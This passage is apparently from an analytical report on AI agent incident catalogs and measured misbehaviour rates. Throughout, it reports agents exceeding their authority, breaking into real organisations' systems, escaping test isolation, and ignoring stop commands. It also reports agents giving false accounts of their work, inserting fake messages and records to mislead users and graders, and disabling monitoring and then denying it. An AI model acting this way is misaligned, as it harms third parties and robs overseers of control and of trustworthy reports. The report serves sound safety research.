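| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of several deliberate steps or of concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both covert and unwanted | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest passing score. With a threshold of 6, the study would have found 182 incidents instead of 698.

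Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check Claude's scores. After correction for chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 out of 1, and Claude's agreement with their combined rating was 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that Claude judges better than an expert, because a combined rating contains less random error than one person's, and because the researchers had picked Claude from nine models for its performance on these same posts.

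The rarity of real cases is a bigger problem. Claude passed only one in 205 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly passed one in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts it passed would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. But Claude had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error, which should have kept false alarms down.

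Merging duplicates was also difficult. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's email, accounted for 112 posts. Five posts about Replit count as five incidents, although one is a roundup and the other four describe two events. One of those events, the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, happened in July 2025, before the study period. Such errors barely change the total, but the Lemkin case shows that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them.

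### The matplotlib case

The only incident that scored 8 took place in February 2026. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. He did so because an AI had written it, according to Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The agent then looked up information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". According to some posts on X, the agent also resubmitted its change under a different persona.

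The agent's owner later published its system prompt, which didn't explicitly call for anything like the attack. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent probably chose the attack to get its code accepted. That conclusion depends on the published prompt being complete.

The evidence is otherwise unusually good, because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the agent's post was public. This was the study's highest-scoring case, but a public attack is a poor example of covert scheming unless the second persona counts as concealment. The known harm was to one volunteer's reputation, which is level 1 or 2 on the severity scale used for the chatbot incidents.

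### Why the monthly count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their study and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. The 95% interval for this ratio is about 3.4 to 7 after allowing for incidents clustering on certain days, so chance doesn't explain the rise.

People may have been complaining more. Posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. If more complaining accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the increase, a factor of 2.9 remains unexplained.

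Growth in the number of agent users could account for much of the increase. A screenshot of an agent deleting files is stronger evidence than one of a chatbot giving a strange answer, so if people on X switched from chatbots to agents, more of their complaints would pass the threshold even if agents behaved as before. To explain the increase, agent use would have had to grow about threefold in four months. The usage index of Trout and colleagues grew 4.5-fold a year, or about 1.6-fold in four months, but it mostly measures consumer use of chatbots, and agent use may have grown much faster.

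New products are another possible cause. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and both the matplotlib agent and the one that deleted the email ran on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also released models better suited to agent work during the study. A single carelessly designed product can raise the total even if the others stay the same. To test this, researchers would need the number of incidents and users for each product.

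Users may also have become more willing to post good evidence. The matplotlib and email stories both came out in the last month of the study, and people who have just read about a runaway agent are more likely to share their own screenshots. The comparison with other posts doesn't rule this out, because it measures how much people complained, not how well they documented their complaints.

The researchers accept that any of these could have contributed. Their data show a real increase in well-documented complaints but are only weak evidence that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

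### The Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which reported 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Observatory logged a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, against an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. News outlets mistakenly called July's total the record. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the last 32 days of the study, which had 319 incidents. These figures are consistent without any change of method, and IT之家 mentions none.

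A rate of 10.5 a day gives 315 incidents in 30 days, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between 315 and 338. The doubling from June to July is too large to be due to chance, but June was unusually low. Outsiders can't tell whether agents behaved better in June or people posted less.

The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by August 9. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) dates all of them to 2026, while The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers incidents from November onward, so it is unclear how many of the study's 698 incidents the total includes. Depending on that number, the average from mid-March to early August was between 6.4 and 9 incidents a day, lower than in the study's last month. At the 47% monthly growth that Shaffer Shane and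 colleagues had estimated, there would have been about 1,900 incidents in July alone.

Some of the newer cases are more clearly deceptive than the matplotlib one. In one, an agent inserted fake user messages into a conversation to make it look as if the user had agreed. Another agent made up an instruction to delete a directory of source code and wrote it in its user's style. According to CLTR's report, most of the recorded incidents caused no major harm.

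The OECD's automated Monitor also recorded the news, but its single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers all 300 or so July incidents. The month's agent misbehavior therefore counts as one incident there, compared with 306 in the other database.

### METR's list

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models and the risks they pose, keeps a much shorter list. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It had 44 entries in June 2026:

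- 18 from METR's own tests of models;
- 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models;
- three from an OpenAI blog post;
- two that companies shared anonymously.

The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior. METR rates each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stayed within its task, while one in the highest resisted people who were actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier. It ranks overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and deception by how hard the behavior would have been to discover.

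In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who checked its work closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That conclusion is sound for the 44 cases, but METR could list only cases that somebody had discovered. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence, the incident would be missing. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. The rule of three, which bounds the rate of an event that has not yet occurred, doesn't apply because the 44 cases aren't a random sample.

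The list is also a poor guide to which company's agents behave worst. Anthropic accounts for almost half the entries because it describes such incidents in its system cards, while a company that published nothing could have no entries. METR itself found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating but listed only those it thought most interesting.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of attacks, security flaws and agents' own failures, built by researchers at the software company Anaconda. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records, research papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Every record needed a working source and a supporting quotation.

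One person labeled the records and another reviewed them all. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. Anaconda sells security products for agents, which the researchers disclose as a conflict of interest.

Many of the records describe events in which nothing bad happened to anyone:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
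|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues used the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Actual harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24%. This figure is a share of cataloged incidents, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent does harm or the chance that an agent's mistake does harm.

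The registry's count of 336 records depends on what people choose to publish. If security researchers demonstrated 100 more harmless attacks, the share of records with actual harm would fall from 24% to 19% (81 of 436) without any agent becoming safer. A single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with actual harm. Leaving out that site raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry also omits the millions of runs in which nothing went wrong.

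For the same reason, the records do not show that greater autonomy makes harm more likely. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants that act within a conversation and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 records about assistants are reported flaws or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Among real attacks and failures without an attacker, harm occurred in six of seven records for assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents (91%).

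In a registry of 487 agent incidents, 38 involved an agent built on generative AI that did something wrong without an attacker, and 34 of those involved actual harm. Another 44 failures without an attacker involved physical machines that don't use generative AI. The 38 are the closest to behavioral incidents and the only ones that the chatbot record could help predict.

Those few dozen incidents are also the kind that some safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that in every case an attacker plants an instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during an ordinary task.

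### Agent failures beside chatbot failures

The newest catalog, from November 2026, allows a direct comparison between chatbots and agents. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for known agent products, "agentic" tags, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then read the sources and excluded cases that didn't fit, which left 695 incidents.

The catalog defines agents broadly enough to include Microsoft's Tay, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. It classes 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system took the lead. Most of the low-autonomy incidents are what people would usually call chatbot failures.

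After reading 200 incidents closely, the researchers developed 12 types of failure, and an incident can belong to several. Two of them then classified 139 incidents separately, with agreement of 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type. Eight of the types show how the two groups differ:

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System went beyond what the user had delegated | 38% | 38% |
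| User couldn't tell where information came from | 41% | 17% |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had consequences | 25% | 16% |
| User couldn't easily pause or limit the system | 10% | 15% |
| Failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Nobody could repair the result | 5% | 8% |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 4% | 12% |
| User became dependent on the system | 11% | 2% |

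The system overstepped in the same share of chatbot incidents as agent incidents. Examples include a chatbot that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. The largest relative difference between the two groups is that people had time to step in less often with agents, which supports the argument that an agent's speed removes a protection that chatbot users have.

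Wang and colleagues warn that the counts do not measure how often each failure occurs in use, and they draw no conclusions from the differences. Reporters may find fast, irreversible actions more newsworthy when an agent is involved. The comparison is better evidence that chatbots and agents share types of failure than of how common each type is.

The total of 695 is uncertain. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the catalog, which implies that they missed about 230 in all. They may also have counted some incidents twice. In a small sample, six of 30 distinct incidents appeared in both databases. At that rate, their 979 search results would have contained about 160 duplicates, but they removed only 29. Unless the small sample was unusual, some duplicates remain.

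Several of the high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent. In one, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list it hadn't been asked to change, and it couldn't put that person back. Chatbots can also harm outsiders, as Grok did with its images, but usually because a user asked for something.

### Where the catalogs agree

The four catalogs draw on very different material:

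| Catalog | Cases | Largest group of cases | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | Complaints with modest evidence | Claude |
| METR | 44 | Incidents that Anthropic disclosed | METR and Claude |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Reported security flaws | One curator and one reviewer |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Low-autonomy failures in the news | Two researchers |

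Adding the catalogs' totals would count some of the best-known events more than once. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in three of the four. Because of this overlap, a pattern that appears in all four catalogs is weaker evidence than it would be if the catalogs were independent.

Exceeding authority is prominent in every catalog that focuses on agents' behavior. It is the most common of Wang and colleagues' 12 types, and METR built one of its two scales around it. In the posts from X, a Gemini agent changed its own access to a code repository from read-only to write. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord, then took over a different agent's account and kept posting.

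False accounts of the agent's own work are also common. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most deceptions concerned work the agent had only pretended to do. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations and found a milder version, false claims of finished work, in about one reply in 400. False accounts of work are therefore one of the few failures with both a measured rate in chatbots and many documented cases in agents. Wang and colleagues have no category for them because they classified observable failures and avoided judging a system's intentions.

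Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. In the case behind the 112 posts, a director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and told it several times to stop. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the harm as mostly limited, minor or easy to recover from, with a few exceptions. In one, a stranger asked an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund for a small amount, and it sent him tokens worth about $270,000, after which the price fell by 60%. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Wang and colleagues also report that Lovable's coding agent wrote a flawed access check into more than 170 apps, one of which exposed 18,697 user records.

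The Kiro and Lovable cases could reach level 4, which includes damage across many organizations, but neither catalog records the affected organizations' losses. The deaths that Wang and colleagues describe involve companion chatbots or Tesla's Autopilot, so on current evidence no agent built on a language model has killed anyone through its own actions.

The worst harm and the clearest scheming also tend to occur in different cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a misunderstood instruction could explain most of the severe cases, including the outage and the cryptocurrency loss. The agents that deceived their users most elaborately usually did little damage. The distinction affects the remedy, since better comprehension would prevent misunderstandings but might not reduce deception.

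None of the catalogs contains a catastrophe. This is probably their most reliable finding, because a catastrophe is much harder to overlook than a deleted folder. The lack of any score of 9 in the X study doesn't strengthen this finding, because those scores measure the quality of the evidence, and Claude rated harm separately. The record is also too short to rule out a catastrophe. If agents have been in wide use for two years, zero catastrophes are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 a year. Agents are also gaining access to more important systems, so the past rate may underestimate the future rate.

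Incidents in the summer of 2026 were more serious than most earlier cases. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines three in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their intended limits and acted on real systems without authorization. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during cybersecurity testing that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. The paper places all three at level 2 of the think tank's scale for loss of control. They became public too late to be included in METR's June list or the original X study.

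The catalogs may contain only a small fraction of what developers see. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. Many of these episodes may be trivial, and few may meet any catalog's definition of an incident. The companies also know how many runs their agents made, a number that every catalog lacks.

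## Agent incident rates where the number of runs is known

Three organizations have published both the number of agent runs and the number that went wrong. OpenAI monitored coding agents inside the company and released figures in March 2026, and SecurityBrief New Zealand summarized them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of past tests for agents that had broken into real computer systems. The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a single test in July 2026.

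| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Coding work inside the company | Cybersecurity tests meant to be offline | One cybersecurity test with internet access |
| Runs | Tens of millions | 141,006 | 122 |
| Event counted | Alert at the highest severity | Unauthorized access to a real organization's systems | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations |
| Runs affected | 0 | 6 | 10 |
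| Rate | At most about 1 in 3.3 million | About 1 in 23,500 | About 1 in 12 |
| Known harm | None reported | Break-ins at three organizations | None |
| Time to detect | No event | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | About three days |

Only OpenAI's figures describe ordinary work. The other agents were being tested, so they were not strictly deployed systems, although the people and companies they targeted were real.

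### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitor reviewed the agents' work after the fact for five months. It gave no real conversation its highest severity rating, which the company reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because employees were trying to provoke the agents.

"Tens of millions" of runs means at least ten million. By the rule of three, zero events in ten million runs puts the upper 95% bound on the rate at 3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3.3 million. But this is a bound on events that the monitor would have caught. If it catches only a share d of them, the bound on the true rate becomes

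3 / (10,000,000 × d).

If a monitor catches half of all events, the bound doubles to about 1 in 1.7 million, and if it catches a tenth, the bound rises to 1 in 330,000.

OpenAI has some evidence that d is high, because the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees only report what they notice, and scheming is by definition hard to notice. The evidence is also weaker if there were few reports. If there were 30, for example, then by the rule of three the monitor could still be missing 10% of such cases.

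Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the case it considers most worrying, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring and that one of them had then denied it (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). A monitor that records zero incidents may therefore have missed agents that interfere with monitors.

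The moderate alerts don't give a rate of misbehavior either. A thousand alerts would be one in 10,000 runs if there were ten million runs and one in 50,000 if there were 50 million, but an unknown share came from deliberate tests, and others may have been false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a monitor for outside developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

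### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built some of the tests, it did. In six runs Claude attacked real organizations:

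- In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and Claude went on to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it realized that the target was real.

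Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. That interval is calculated as if the six runs were independent, but four came from one test with one confusing name. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 227,000 to 1 in 16,000.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April, and Anthropic found all three incidents on July 24, the day after it started looking. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything. Until then, Anthropic had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so for most of the time between the attacks and their discovery, nobody was looking for them.

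The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs, but the seventh can't be added to the rate above because it wasn't among the 141,006 runs.

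Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The choice of denominator now matters enormously:

| Denominator | Runs affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 cybersecurity runs in the first review | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
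| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, though it describes nearly the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, so they hardly count as exposure. The first rate is the best of the three for cybersecurity tests, but none of them is much help for ordinary use.

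Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. Its later assessment found that the models had dismissed good evidence to the contrary and had taken harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task. When the researchers restarted the research model from points before it stopped its attack, it continued the attack most of the time. It may therefore have stopped in the original run by luck, and a count of three incidents is a poor guide to how bad the next three would be.

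### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI compared two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them, in a total of 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The 95% interval is about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent.

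The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

AISI counted 19 separate actions in these ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI knows of no harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

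Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which dates the activity to July 25 through 28. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Detection took about three days, and containment was far faster than in most of the chatbot cases.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also had a faulty task description that led agents to believe they had to exceed the task's limits to succeed. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

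An interval that assumes independent runs is therefore too narrow. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval around 8.2% would stretch from about 3% to 23%. The figure of 30 is only an illustration, because calculating the right number requires knowing which agents influenced which.

### Why two rates differ by a factor of 1,900

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although both describe cybersecurity tests in the same year, some with the same model. Both figures are probably right, but they measure different things.

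Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, and the most serious of those actions failed. If none of AISI's ten runs gained unauthorized access to anyone's systems, the count by Anthropic's definition would be zero in 122, and the upper limit on the rate by the rule of three would be 2.5%. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 is well below that limit, so the two results might not conflict under a common definition.

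Every AISI run had open internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained access, but it may not have had a working connection and found it in all of them. If only one run in 100 had offered a real opportunity, the rate among those runs would have been 1 in 235.

The tasks also differed in how often an agent could succeed honestly. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more "creative" and less acceptable methods. This fits several of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude had failed to reach its intended target. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

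Selection also affects the comparison. AISI published figures for this test because something had gone wrong in it, while Anthropic's denominator includes many tests in which nothing did. If AISI had run 99 other tests of the same size without an incident, its overall rate would have been 10 in 12,200, or 0.08%. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behavior, which could eventually provide a fairer denominator.

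Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, but their effects multiply. Three differences that each changed the rate 12-fold would account for nearly all of the gap (12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728). The mix of models also widens the gap, since Mythos 5 accounted for over a third of AISI's runs and nearly all of the misbehavior.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

We can't calculate a rate for the largest known agent incident because there is no usable count of runs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, and were looking for a way to get a passing score.

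skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the victim's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the models that its users download. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also copied some private test data to a public page.

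METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

The 700 agents were 3.5% of the total if "tens of thousands" means 20,000, and 0.8% if it means 90,000. Even an exact total would not give a meaningful rate, because the agents recruited one another and most of the 700 joined an attack that others had begun. Without the shared messages, there might have been no attack. It makes more sense to count this as one incident in one set of tests, which is far too little to estimate a rate from.

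Most of the activity also came from an unusual model, an internal one built for research that OpenAI never intended to release and describes as highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on which team's discovery is counted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorized message on May 12, during training. In late May, an internal team saw such messages and also saw agents using the internet without permission. On July 5, the security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but it didn't know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the whole operation,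 and a day later they connected it to Hugging Face.

Somebody at OpenAI therefore detected the problem after about two weeks, but the people who could stop it did not detect it until day 68. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also disregarded early warnings about ChatGPT's flattery in 2025.

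The incident also limits what we can conclude from the March figures. OpenAI's monitors covered most internal coding by then, but they didn't run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitor.

The tasks that the agents discussed with one another were mostly difficult ones. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't finish, which gives them more time to find one another, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone.

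Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They reviewed the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13, but not how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached or how OpenAI investigated it. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI separately had the security firm CrowdStrike check its own findings.

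In more than 7% of the transcripts, the reviewers found false records that agents had inserted while testing whether they could mislead the software grading them. These records were small and easy to spot. In June, METR had concluded from its list of 44 incidents that routine monitoring could have caught every one, but monitoring that relies on transcripts becomes less dependable once agents can alter them.

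Later searches found more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had usually discovered them months later. In one, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency on June 26 to finish a task, and OpenAI learned of it in September. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Any rate calculated in July from the incidents known then would have been much too low.

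### Newer rates from system cards

Developers now include some agent incident rates in the system cards for new models. Most come from simulations designed to elicit misbehavior, so they are far higher than rates in ordinary work.

| Model | Setting | Rate of improper or harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult or impossible tasks | 48% of cases |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same test | 0% of cases |
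| Claude Mythos 5 | Recreation of its cybersecurity incident | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | The same test | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 690 simulated workplace tasks | 2.5% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Monitored use inside Anthropic | Below 0.01% of completions |

OpenAI built the test in the first two rows after the Hugging Face intrusion, to see whether a model that gets stuck will go beyond its authorized target. The fall from 48% to zero is large, but OpenAI says only that Sol ran without the usual safeguards and doesn't make clear whether Astra did too. This could matter a great deal, because in another test based on the same incident, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The company had also begun training its next models to stop safely when a task is impossible,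 so Astra may do better on this test than in situations nobody has anticipated.

MindStudio, a software company, reports that Astra did less well in simulated cybersecurity challenges, pursuing unauthorized actions in two of 500 runs (0.4%). What MindStudio calls an earlier configuration did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It is unclear whether that configuration had a different model, instructions or safeguards, so the 30-fold improvement is hard to interpret.

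Anthropic's recreation shows a smaller improvement, from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for its successors. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, and some might have stopped if the targets had been real. But Mythos 5 also stated that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems, so the statement alone is not very reassuring.

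The best figure for everyday office work comes from an updated version of the WorkBench test, which gentic.news summarizes. Claude Opus 4.8 caused unintended harm in 2.5% of 690 simulated tasks, or about 17 of them, with an interval of roughly 1.6% to 4%. GPT-4 did so in 26% of tasks in March 2024. The remaining errors include rare cases of irreversible harm. OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take similar actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

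A model's failure rate can vary greatly from test to test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in a test of destructive actions, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. In another test, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, and Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25% of the time.

The figures from Anthropic's internal monitoring are closest to ordinary use. Anthropic caught Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, or to gain access it shouldn't have, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). The company reports the same upper limit for improper actions by Mythos 5.1. At exactly 0.01%, a run of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing an improper action, or less if such actions cluster in a few difficult runs.

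Anthropic describes Opus 5's rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This is at least ten times the internal rate, even after converting the latter to runs of 200 completions. To estimate how often Mythos 5 will misbehave on its own systems, a company would therefore need to know which of the two settings its work resembles, and this may vary by task.

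## Estimating agent incidents from the chatbot record

Chatbots caused about 3.5 serious incidents a year in the four years after ChatGPT's release. A rough forecast for agents in 2027 can start from that rate and adjust it for the ways in which agents differ:

serious agent incidents = chatbot incidents a year × growth in use × change in failures per use × share of failures that nobody stops.

Multiplying the result by the share of incidents that cause irreversible harm gives the number of such incidents. The formula starts from a guess that agents in 2026 caused serious incidents as often as chatbots did in an average year, then projects one year forward.

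| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot incidents a year | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | List of chatbot incidents, with its 95% interval |
| Growth in use, 2026 to 2027 | 2 | 4.5 | 36 | Low: guess. Middle: usage index of Trout and colleagues. High: the same index, with longer tasks |
| Change in failures per use | 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.5 | Low: WorkBench office tasks. Middle: incident-to-usage ratio. High: guess based on one kind of ChatGPT failure |
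| Share that nobody stops | 27% | 63.5% | 100% | Low: Anthropic's study of tool calls. Middle and high: guesses |
| Share that nobody can undo | 0.8% | 10% | 50% | Low: Anthropic's study of tool calls. Middle and high: guesses |

### Growth in use and in task length

Nobody has published a count of agent runs across the industry. The closest substitutes measure the use of AI models in general. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced models more than quadrupled in 2025, and that their usage index grew about 4.5-fold a year. Forecasts of the 2030 market for agents range from around a hundred billion dollars to several trillion, so forecasters disagree greatly about how common agents will be.

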